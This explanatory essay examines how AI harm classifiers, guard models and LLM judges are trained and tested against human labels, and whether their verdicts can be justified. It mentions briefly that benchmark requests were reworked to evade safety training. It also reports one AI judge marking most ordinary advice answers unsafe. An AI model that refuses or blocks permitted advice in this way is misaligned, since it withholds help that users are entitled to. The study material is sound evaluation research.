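# Can AI judgements of harm be justified, or do they only reproduce human labels?

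## What happens when an AI system judges something harmful?

Online platforms and AI companies use machine learning to decide whether a post, a request to a chatbot or a chatbot's answer is harmful. To build most of these systems, someone wrote a rule, other people used it to label thousands of examples, and engineers adjusted a model until its output came close to those labels. Developers then usually test the model by counting how often it matches human labels. One view is that such a system can only reproduce human opinion, because it gives the verdict that people gave or would give, whatever their reasons. Another is that a judgement can be sound wherever it came from, since people also learn much of what they know about harm from others. The dispute is partly about how the systems work and partly about what "justified" means.

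The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each moderation decision in a "statement of reasons". The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted about 3.8 billion statements over six months of 2026, or roughly 21 million a day, and 43% of the decisions were fully automatic. Many of the decisions concern unsafe products or missing consumer information, so the number of harm judgements is smaller.

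### From a guideline to a verdict

The following post is invented. A woman writes in a neighbourhood group:

> My ex sent me this last night: "I know where you live and I am going to kill you." I don't know if he means it. What should I do?

The platform and its guideline are also invented: *Remove threats of death or serious injury. Do not remove a threat that someone shares in order to condemn it or to raise awareness of it.* The wording follows Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy, which bans threats that could lead to death and exempts those "shared in awareness-raising or condemning context". A woman who asks for advice fits neither description exactly. The policy does allow a victim's "plea for help", but only in its line on kidnappings and abductions.

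To build a training set, the platform sends a sample of posts to annotators, who are usually paid and judge one item at a time with the guideline beside them. Five of them get the woman's post. The first sees a death threat and marks the post harmful. The second does the same within a few seconds. The third reads to the end, considers the exception and marks the post harmful because she decides that asking a question is neither condemning nor raising awareness. The fourth marks it not harmful because the woman is the target of the threat, not its author. The fifth also marks it not harmful, but his reason is that he thinks anyone who publishes such a message is condemning it, so the exception applies.

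The annotators voted three to two, so the post is labelled "harmful". Majority voting is an established practice. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) examines two datasets of offensive text labelled by majority vote, and a third that records the share of annotators who found a comment toxic, so that four out of five gives 0.8. By that method the woman's post would get 0.6, and it would still count as offensive under the paper's cut-off of 0.5. Discussion might have reversed the outcome, because the fourth annotator could have pointed out who was threatening whom. For *TWGuard* (2026), a safety filter built for a local language setting, at least two annotators judged each item and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

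Under any of these procedures, the label records a verdict but not the reasons for it. An engineer reading the dataset sees only "harmful" and cannot tell that one annotator struggled with the exception while another never reached it. The platform then treats the label as ground truth, meaning that it counts as correct in training and testing even if it is wrong.

Training comes next. The model turns the text of a post into a score *p* between 0 and 1. The label *y* is 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful, and a loss function measures the distance between the two. A common choice is

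loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

Suppose the untrained model gives the woman's post a score of 0.3. With a label of 1, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. At a score of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. If the platform had used the share of 0.6 as *y* instead, the loss would be lowest at a score of 0.6. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of posts. The formula includes only the score and the label, not the guideline or what the annotators were thinking. Any feature of the text that helps predict labels will therefore lower the loss, whether it is the relation between the writer and the threat or just the words "kill you".

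Some months later the man writes again, and the woman posts nearly the same question. This time no annotator reads it. The trained model gives it a score of 0.84, which does not necessarily mean an 84% chance that the post is harmful. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that IBM's harm detectors were often overconfident, notably on text whose style differed from their training data. People who used one of the detectors in an internal test site complained that it marked innocuous text as hate.

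Turning the score into a decision is a separate step. Meta (2022) described how, on its platforms, one model predicts whether content breaks a rule and another system then deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer, depending on thresholds that people choose. If the invented platform removes everything above 0.8, the woman's post disappears and she gets a notice that it broke the rule on threats. If removal starts at 0.9 and warnings at 0.6, the same post with the same score stays up behind a warning screen. Companies change these thresholds. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". A year and a half later, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of its enforcement, roughly the share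 of its actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook.

Removing a quoted threat is a realistic mistake for an AI system. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested eight hate-speech detectors on posts that repeat hateful claims in order to reject them. The detectors marked between 4% and 26% of these posts as hateful, but the detector with the lowest rate also missed 61% of the real hate speech. These models are now old, but the woman's post may be harder to classify than the ones in that test because she does not openly reject the words she quotes.

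### Where people enter each kind of system

The model in the story is a harm classifier, which learns from labelled examples and gives each item a harm score or a category. OpenAI's Moderation API, which developers use to screen text, runs on classifiers of this type. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a fixed policy, and that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. The policy text is never part of its input. Human verdicts shape the classifier through the training labels, and developers often use human verdicts again to test it. For example, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares a new AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting the system make real enforcement decisions.

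Guard models do similar work for chatbots, screening what users ask and often what the chatbot answers. Some rely heavily on human labels. *ExpGuard* (2026), which reviews earlier guard models, lists one whose developers trained and tested it on 15,000 human-annotated examples. Others combine human and machine verdicts. The developers of *GLiGuard* (2026) used human labels for whether a prompt or response was safe, then had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, assign each unsafe item to one of 14 harm categories. Machine verdicts can also come before human ones. For *TWGuard*, scores from OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, determined which texts the annotators saw.

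A guard model doesn't even need labels on individual training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a filter for incoming prompts. Its developers generated harmful and harmless training examples from a "constitution", a written statement of what the filter should block and allow. Human judgement enters mainly through this constitution. If it didn't cover people who quote threats made against them, the filter's judgement of the woman's case would depend on which examples happened to be generated.

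A policy-reading model receives the written rule together with each item it judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict and a chain of reasoning. A platform that wanted to protect the woman's post could add a sentence about victims who ask for help, and the new rule would apply at once, without retraining. The method still relies on human verdicts on single items, however. OpenAI developed it on an internal tool, which it first rewarded for matching the judgements of human experts. It also tests the released model against a "golden set" of labels. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger version a score of 46.3% on a strict test in which an answer counts only if it matches the golden labels under every policy supplied. The internal tool scored 52.2%, and the general model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard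 scored 32.5%. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the policy-reading model.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the outputs of other models. If the woman asks a chatbot her question, the developer can use a judge to check whether the reply is safe, possibly without anyone reading it. OpenAI used LLM judges for the safety scores in the same report. They checked each answer against the relevant company policy and recorded whether it was "not_unsafe". People influence such verdicts through the policy text, and sometimes through preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person liked better. Developers use these data to train reward models, which can also serve as judges. Achintalwar and colleagues tested their detectors against human or AI judges, including reward models, and treated the judge's verdict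 as the ground truth. When the judge is an AI, the human verdict is at least one step removed from that ground truth.

### Explanatory and justifying reasons

If the woman asks why her post disappeared, an honest engineer might tell her which words raised its score. That would not explain what was wrong with the post, which she might also want to know.

Philosophers draw this distinction for human conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, but the government introduces it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The effect on obesity is a justifying reason because it counts in favour of the tax. The shareholding is an explanatory reason because it led the government to introduce the tax.

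The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes the motivating reason, which is whatever the person takes to favour the act. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. The supposed infidelity motivates him, his belief in it explains the killing, and nothing justifies it. It is doubtful that a classifier has motivating reasons. But something does lead to its score, so one can ask for the explanatory reason without first settling whether the classifier has a mind. The encyclopedia's subject is reasons for acting, and a harm verdict is closer to a belief, but the distinction between explaining and justifying applies to beliefs too, because what led someone to a verdict may have no bearing on whether it is correct.

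The fourth annotator called the post harmless because the woman was the target. That fact also counts in favour of calling it harmless, so in her case the two kinds of reason are the same.

### Three senses of "justified"

A harm verdict can be justified by being reliable, meaning that it comes from a process that usually gets such verdicts right. Reliabilism, a position in the theory of knowledge, applies this test to beliefs in general. A verdict can also be justified because the system based it on the features that make the item harmful or harmless. Or it can be defensible to the person affected, who must be able to understand, assess and dispute the reasons. European law requires something like this last kind of justification. According to the European Commission, a statement of reasons must be clear and specific and must cite the law or the term of service behind the decision.

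A single verdict on the woman's post can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the classifier removes her post because it contains "kill you". It is right about 97 in 100 posts that contain a death threat, because most people who write such words mean them as threats. The process is reliable, but the words that led to the score are another person's, and she has threatened nobody.

A correct verdict can have the same fault. The system might leave the post up only because posts containing "What should I do?" were nearly always harmless in its training data. That phrase is a proxy, meaning that it tends to appear in harmless posts but does not make them harmless. It would also count in favor of a man who wrote "I am going to kill you. What should I do, wait at your house or at your work?" Conversely, a tired moderator who gets a third of his cases wrong may still leave this post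 up because he notices that the woman is the target.

Whether the platform can defend the verdict to her is a separate question. If the notice mentions only "our rules on violence", she cannot tell which sentence was at fault or whether an exception exists. Facebook's users were once in roughly that position. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, pointed out in *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024) that the public version of the rule left out the exception for raising awareness, so people did not know they could rely on it. Meta's current text includes it. A much better notice would quote the sentence at fault, explain that the exception covers only condemnation and awareness-raising, and offer an appeal. She could understand that explanation and argue with it. But a member of staff might have written it for all cases of this type, long before the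 classifier reacted to two words in her post.

Calling the classifier reliable raises another problem. Three of the five annotators marked her original post harmful, so in a test against their labels, removing it counts as correct, and a system that left it up because she was the one in danger would be marked wrong.

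## What does agreement with human labels show?

Developers usually test a harm classifier on labelled posts that were not in its training data. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels. Accuracy is a poor guide for harm because most posts are harmless. If annotators mark one post in six as harmful, a system that never flags anything is 83% accurate.

Developers therefore report precision and recall as well. Precision is the share of flagged posts that annotators labelled harmful, and recall is the share of posts labelled harmful that the system flagged. A system that flags only the most blatant threats may have high precision and low recall. One that flags everything has perfect recall, but in this example its precision is one in six. Both figures change with the threshold for flagging, so researchers often add the ROC AUC. This is the chance that a randomly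 chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each flagged as many items as before but picked them at random. Suppose two annotators read the same 600 posts, each flags 100 of them, and they agree on 510, or 85%. By chance they would agree on (1/6)² + (5/6)², or about 72%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46, so their agreement is a little under halfway from chance to perfect.

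The figure is low because when one annotator flags a post, the other agrees just over half the time. Both flag 55 posts, neither flags 455, and only one flags the other 90. If a developer used the first annotator's verdicts as labels and tested the second as a classifier, the second's precision and recall would both be 55%.

Real annotators can disagree this much. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of expert moderators on a popular Reddit forum, whose kappa (in a version for larger groups of raters) was also 0.46. It also cites a set of about 24,000 tweets for which the labelling company reported 92% agreement. A majority of annotators saw hate speech in 5% of the tweets, and all of them did in only 1.3%. So annotators can agree on 92% of verdicts and still disagree about most of the tweets that anyone might call hateful.

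### When some of the labels are wrong

Precision, recall and kappa compare one set of verdicts with another. If some of the labels are wrong, a correct verdict can lower a system's score.

Suppose every post is either harmful or harmless, the labels are wrong on a share *e* of posts, and the system is wrong on a share *d*. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to go wrong on a mislabelled post than on any other. It matches the label when both are right, which happens (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) of the time. It also matches when both are wrong, because with only two possible verdicts two wrong ones must be the same. Measured agreement is therefore

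*A* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) + *de*.

Suppose 15% of the labels on 2,000 posts are wrong, and a system is wrong 5% of the time. On the 1,700 correctly labelled posts, the system matches 1,615 labels. On the 300 mislabelled posts, it is right 285 times, and the developer counts each of these verdicts as a mistake. On the other 15, it makes the same error as the annotators, and the developer counts these verdicts as correct. The system matches 1,630 labels in total, so it scores 81.5% even though it is right 95% of the time. A developer who chose by score would instead pick a system that copied every label, which would score 100% but be right only 85% of the time.

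A much worse system, one that copies the labels but departs from them at random on 18.5% of posts, would also score 81.5% but be right on only about 72%. Without the assumption of independence, the possible range is wider still. The system disagrees with 370 labels. If those include all 300 wrong ones, it has made only 70 mistakes and is right 96.5% of the time. If they include none of them, it has made 670 mistakes and is right 66.5% of the time. The score alone therefore can't show whether a system judges harm well or just copies the labels with some errors.

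If the developer knew *e* and the errors were independent, they could solve the formula for the system's error rate: *d* = (1 − *e* − *A*) / (1 − 2*e*), which here gives back 5%. But measuring *e* requires verdicts more accurate than the labels. Independence is also doubtful, since whatever misleads annotators may mislead the system too. When the woman quoted her ex's death threat, two annotators marked her post harmful without noticing who was threatening whom. A classifier trained on many such labels may learn the same mistake, which would raise its agreement with the labels while making it less accurate. Random labelling errors do less of this damage because they contain no pattern to learn. The calculation also assumes that each post has a right answer, which is less obvious where careful annotators disagree.

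Agreement is still informative when the labels are very good. If 1% of the labels are wrong and a system matches 98% of them, it must be right on between 97% and 99% of posts, whether or not the errors are independent. Labels of that quality are hard to get for harm.

### Scoring against every annotator

In 2021, the best published system for detecting toxic comments had a ROC AUC of 0.95 on a public dataset from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and the task looked nearly solved. Developers had calculated such scores against one combined label per comment, as if the annotators had all agreed. Gordon and colleagues instead asked how many annotators would accept each verdict.

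To answer this, the researchers had to separate real differences of opinion from slips, in which an annotator departs from her usual verdict. The dataset holds 1.8 million comments, most with several annotators, and about 100,000 of the annotations came from people who had labelled the same comment more than once. If an annotator slips with probability *p*, two of her answers to the same comment differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The researchers could therefore estimate *p* from how often people contradicted themselves. For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, this happened 29% of the time, which puts *p* at about 18%. The researchers discounted the estimated slips and drew ten labels per comment from what remained. Each label counted as a correct answer, even if others for the same comment contradicted it.

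They then scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's verdict. It would be perfect in the usual test, but against the individual verdicts its ROC AUC was 0.73 and its recall was 0.49. No classifier that must give one verdict per comment can do better on this measure. A real model, built to a design popular in Jigsaw's public competition, was almost at that limit, as its ROC AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The same adjustment made much less difference to tasks on which people mostly agree. The majority verdict was still 91% accurate for recognising objects in photographs and 99.7% accurate for telling a word's senses apart.

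The exact ceiling for toxicity is uncertain, because a second way of estimating slips gave 0.81. The researchers also checked their method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. The adjustment moved the ROC AUC only about a third of the way towards the value based on those annotators' usual verdicts.

The models in this test are now old, but the method still applies to any dataset that keeps its annotators' separate verdicts. It estimates how many annotators would object to a decision. It cannot show whether they would be right to object, because it removes only occasional mistakes. If an annotator marks every quoted threat as harmful, the method treats her verdict as a settled opinion. The result also depends on who the annotators are, and they may not resemble the people who use the platform.

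### Perspective API as target and standard

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A toxicity score can closely match human labels and still lack construct validity if the labels recorded something other than toxicity.

Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, was for years the standard tool for scoring toxicity. A developer sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as threats, insults and profanity. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it was originally meant to help human moderators. It was free and fast, and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day.

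Researchers adopted Perspective API as a measuring instrument. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 mainly tested it, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

Jigsaw's published definition describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also likely to make others quit the conversation. But its instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment was rude or if it seemed likely to drive people away, so the labels did not follow the definition. The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful, since one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds. Perspective also scores a text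 without information about who is speaking to whom, so a joke between friends and an insult to a stranger get the same score if the words are the same.

Perspective's toxicity scores were even less valid when researchers used them to measure things other than toxicity. On tweets from members of the US Congress, their F1 against human judgements of political incivility never exceeded 0.33, whatever threshold the researchers chose. F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. This result shows that toxicity scores were a poor measure of incivility, but it does not show that Perspective was bad at finding toxicity.

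Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. Hartmann and colleagues report that around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of tests, also changed, even though the models' answers were the same. Jigsaw had good reason to update the tool, because slurs and coded language change. But without version numbers, researchers could not tell whether a new language model was less toxic than an old one or had only been scored more leniently.

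The most serious problem was circularity. Researchers trained models on Perspective scores and then graded those models with Perspective. The models' errors were therefore not independent of Perspective's errors, because the models had learned from its scores. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A model that learned from such scores to avoid that sentence would get a better grade for its mistake. Developers who filtered training text with Perspective and then used it to evaluate the resulting model had the same problem, because the evaluation could not reveal what the filter had wrongly removed.

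Perspective may not have been worse than its rivals. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published training data and evaluations of bias, so outsiders know far more about Perspective's faults than about the faults of closed competitors. Perspective also did better than academic hate-speech models on real-world data, though it still did badly.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will end on 31 December 2026. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun a test that depends on it. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so later tools can still be compared with it. Researchers cannot tell from this archive why a text got its score, because Jigsaw has not released the model or full details of its annotators. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to have fixed, citable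 versions. That would make results repeatable, but the tool could still measure the wrong thing.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

LLM judges now do much of the grading that Perspective used to do. Their verdicts also need checking, which developers usually do by measuring agreement with people.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that four language models with public weights gave to harmful requests. The requests came from HarmBench, an established test set, and many were reworked to get past the models' safety training. People labelled 6,642 answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' verdicts and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

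The main comparison used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average the four judges did only slightly better. On answers to unaltered requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's judge ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Changing the threshold did not help much. On one model's answers, a judge called JailJudge had a ROC AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on how the researchers had elicited the answers.

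These results are much worse than the high agreement reported when the judges were introduced, partly because the researchers used only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. They did this because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. The study therefore measures how well judges separate real harm from another judge's false alarms, which is harder than grading ordinary answers. The judges also date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

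The labels also raise a question of construct validity. The labellers assessed whether a model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A judge that looked for usable instructions would agree less with these labels, even if it was right about the danger.

The study also tested whether a panel of judges would be safer than one. For each judge, the researchers looked only at answers that all the other judges had misjudged. The judge's accuracy dropped sharply on these answers, in one case to 17%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if the judges' errors were independent. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. A vote among judges can therefore correct errors they make separately, but not errors they share.

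A simple correction is to multiply the reported rate of harmful answers by the judge's precision. If a judge finds that 80% of attempts produced harm, but people confirm only half of the answers it flagged, the corrected rate is 40%. In one comparison, the attack that had looked most successful ranked as the least successful after this correction. The corrected estimate is better, but it requires new human labels whenever the judge's precision changes, and in this study precision changed with both the model and the attack. The researchers also offer a test restricted to the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. This test gives steadier comparisons between models, but it provides little evidence about the harms that judges find difficult. Gordon and colleagues had made a similar criticism of removing disputed items, because users will still meet such cases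 once the system is in use.

Judges also agree more on some kinds of harm than on others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six language models the same answers to assess. Each model gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer was safe, was helpful, refused the request, explained itself, included warnings and took account of cultural cues. The English set had 300 questions on topics such as financial advice and automated decisions, and 56 on violence and other overt harms. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote all the answers, and the researchers had them translated into five more languages.

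The judges' verdicts on whether the English advice was safe matched 74% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of raters, was −0.04, so the judges agreed no more than chance would predict. Their verdicts on overt harms matched 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. A low alpha needs careful interpretation, because a few disagreements can pull it close to zero when nearly every verdict is "safe". Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the percentage of matching verdicts and alpha.

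The disagreement over advice was partly about what safety requires. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, marked most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges were more permissive. The study had no human labels as a standard, so it cannot show which judges were right.

A judge can also contradict itself. In one case Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google, called an English answer safe but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English answer also lacked. Such a contradiction is good evidence of a fault, since at least one verdict must be wrong if the translation is accurate. Consistency is much weaker evidence of quality, because a judge that called every answer safe would be consistent in all six languages.

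### Testing with an imperfect judge

A developer may still be able to use a judge that makes mistakes, provided that she knows how often it makes them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, present a statistical test for whether a system's rate of harmful answers is below a chosen limit. It combines a small set of answers labelled by people with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. The human labels give estimates of the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless answers it flags. If the limit is α, a system exactly at the limit would lead the judge to flag this share of answers:

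α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

Suppose the limit on harmful answers is 10% and people have labelled 400 answers, 20 of them harmful. The judge flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and 76 of the 380 harmless ones, so its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 20%. For a system at the limit, the judge should flag 90% of the harmful tenth and 20% of the rest, which is 27% of all answers. The developer then has the judge assess 10,000 further answers. All these rates are estimates, so a result just below 27% is not enough to pass the system. Feng and colleagues' formula subtracts a margin for the uncertainty. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of passing a system that should fail, the judge must flag fewer than about 23.7% of the answers, which corresponds to an estimated harm rate of 5.3%.

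In this example, using the judge makes the test harder to pass. With the 400 human labels alone, the system would pass a standard test if fewer than about 7.5% of answers were harmful. The 10,000 extra verdicts do not make up for the judge's many false alarms, because almost all of the margin comes from estimating its error rates from a small number of human labels. If the judge wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless answers, the cut-off would be about 8.2%, and using the judge would help. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when a judge is good enough to improve on human labels alone. Their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers broadly matched this condition, although existing methods for combining human and AI labels often detected safe systems more reliably than theirs did.

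The method limits the risk of wrongly passing a system only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets of answers, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy changed depending on which model they were judging. A developer who measured the judge's error rates on last year's chatbot would need new human labels for this year's.

The test also treats the human labels as correct. Its correction resembles the earlier calculation with *d* and *e*, but it now corrects for the judge's errors, measured against the human labels. A developer could correct for the people's errors too, but only with a further set of verdicts known to be right. Feng and colleagues warn against confusing statistical validity with "objective moral correctness" and note that any bias in the annotations carries over into the result. If the annotators marked every quoted threat as harmful, a chatbot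 could fail the test for repeating a threat back to the woman who had received it.

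## What makes a label right or wrong?

To call a label wrong, a developer needs some idea of what would make it right. This is usually easy with photographs. Arhin and colleagues mention a picture of a kayak labelled "dolphin" in a popular image dataset, which is a clear mistake. Toxic comments are harder to label because the same words can be offensive in one setting and normal in another. The researchers relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets in more than one way. Under a strict label, certain words were enough to make a text offensive, while under a relaxed label, annotators considered whether an offensive text could count as normal in some situation. The two labels often differed. The post by the woman who shared her ex's death threat would probably be labelled "offensive" under the strict label and "normal" under the relaxed one, and neither would be a clear mistake.

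### Judging facts and judging rules

Labels also depend on the question annotators answer. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared people who looked for facts with people who decided whether something broke a rule. The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. A dog was unsuitable if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. A comment was not allowed if it was negative about a characteristic such as race or religion, threatened someone or used obscene language.

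For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each version of the task. In the factual version, people saw only the three features and said whether each was present. The researchers then applied the code themselves, counting a violation whenever someone had said at least one feature was present. In the rule version, people read the code, said whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

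Both versions should give the same result, because the codes depend only on the features. But in all four settings, the factual answers implied more violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose factual labels were disputed.

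Part of the gap might come from errors adding up across features. Someone who wrongly reports each of three absent features 5% of the time, independently, will report a false violation about 14% of the time, because one yes is enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they were judging the rule. The gap also remained when the researchers told a further group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone.

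The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts on the rules. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2%, while training the small model on rule verdicts improved it by 5.5%. That comparison is less certain than the others because results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

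The factual models were too harsh only if the rule verdicts were correct. Balagopalan and colleagues treat those verdicts as the target because the aim is to automate that kind of judgement, but they leave open whether people should settle the facts first and then apply the rule. A school that wants no sugary meals might regard the lenient verdicts as the mistakes. The size of the gap may also be different on real platforms, because all the annotators were online workers in the United States or Canada, and the researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present.

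Later work has found similar effects of wording and layout. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected labels for hate speech and offensive language through five versions of the same task, and found that the choice of version affected the models trained on those labels. Language models are also sensitive to the question. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asked models descriptive and normative questions about the same scenarios. When the type of question changed, Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, switched between the verdicts "equal" and "non-equal" on 36% of scenarios. Its answers moved in both directions, whereas the people in the earlier experiment were consistently more lenient about rules.

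A model's verdict can also depend on how much of the policy it sees. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that AI judges were less likely to find a rule broken when they read it as part of a full set of 57 rules than when they read it alone. A platform could therefore get a different verdict on the woman's post by showing a model its whole policy instead of only the section on threats.

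### Asking for opinions or applying one standard

A developer must also decide whether she wants the annotators' own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply the single view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform that wants a model to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones.

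Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" On average, two members of this group agreed on 74% of posts, with a kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its members agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group got the same question as the prescriptive group but only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15. Its members disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that people rely on their own views when guidelines lack detail.

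Detailed guidelines can remove much of the disagreement about hate speech, but agreement shows only that people apply a standard consistently. Röttger and colleagues see another advantage in written guidelines because outsiders can read and challenge the chosen standard.

Disagreement also means something different under each approach. When annotators give their own views, a split vote may reflect a difference of opinion or somebody's error, and the labels alone do not show which. When they apply a guideline, a split means that someone misapplied it or that it is unclear. The five annotators who judged the woman's post had a guideline, so their split was a reason to clarify the exception for shared threats, which the majority vote left unclear.

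Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for questions about facts. They argue that both approaches in the Twitter experiment were descriptive in this sense, because even the prescriptive group judged whether a post was hate speech, not whether it violated a policy. But asking whether a post meets written criteria is close to asking whether it breaks a rule.

### Who disagrees with whom?

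Annotators' judgements sometimes differ by social group. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. In one of these papers, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. In another, people from a region flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders might consider them representative. Disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones reached 71%. Munir and colleagues conclude that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. They also criticise statistical methods that treat annotators as "noisy sensors" and remove their differences as errors.

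The review shows that group differences appear in many settings, but it does not pool the results to estimate how large those differences usually are. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" as well as "label noise", so it may over-represent papers that already treat disagreement as meaningful. It also covered only studies from leading English-language conferences.

Group membership can be a weak guide to how someone will label a post. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, found detectable but generally small demographic differences in labelling. On Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the strongest link was 0.27, between political ideology and the label "speculation". The link between ideology and hate speech labels was 0.17. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026)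 cites earlier findings that individual labelling habits or moral values predict safety labels better than demographic groups do, but its own analysis found that culture still mattered, even in datasets not designed to bring out cultural disagreement.

People within a group disagree as well. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, and argues that dividing people into insiders and outsiders hides differences within each community. A platform that asked one gay annotator about a reclaimed word would learn only that person's view, which other gay users might not share.

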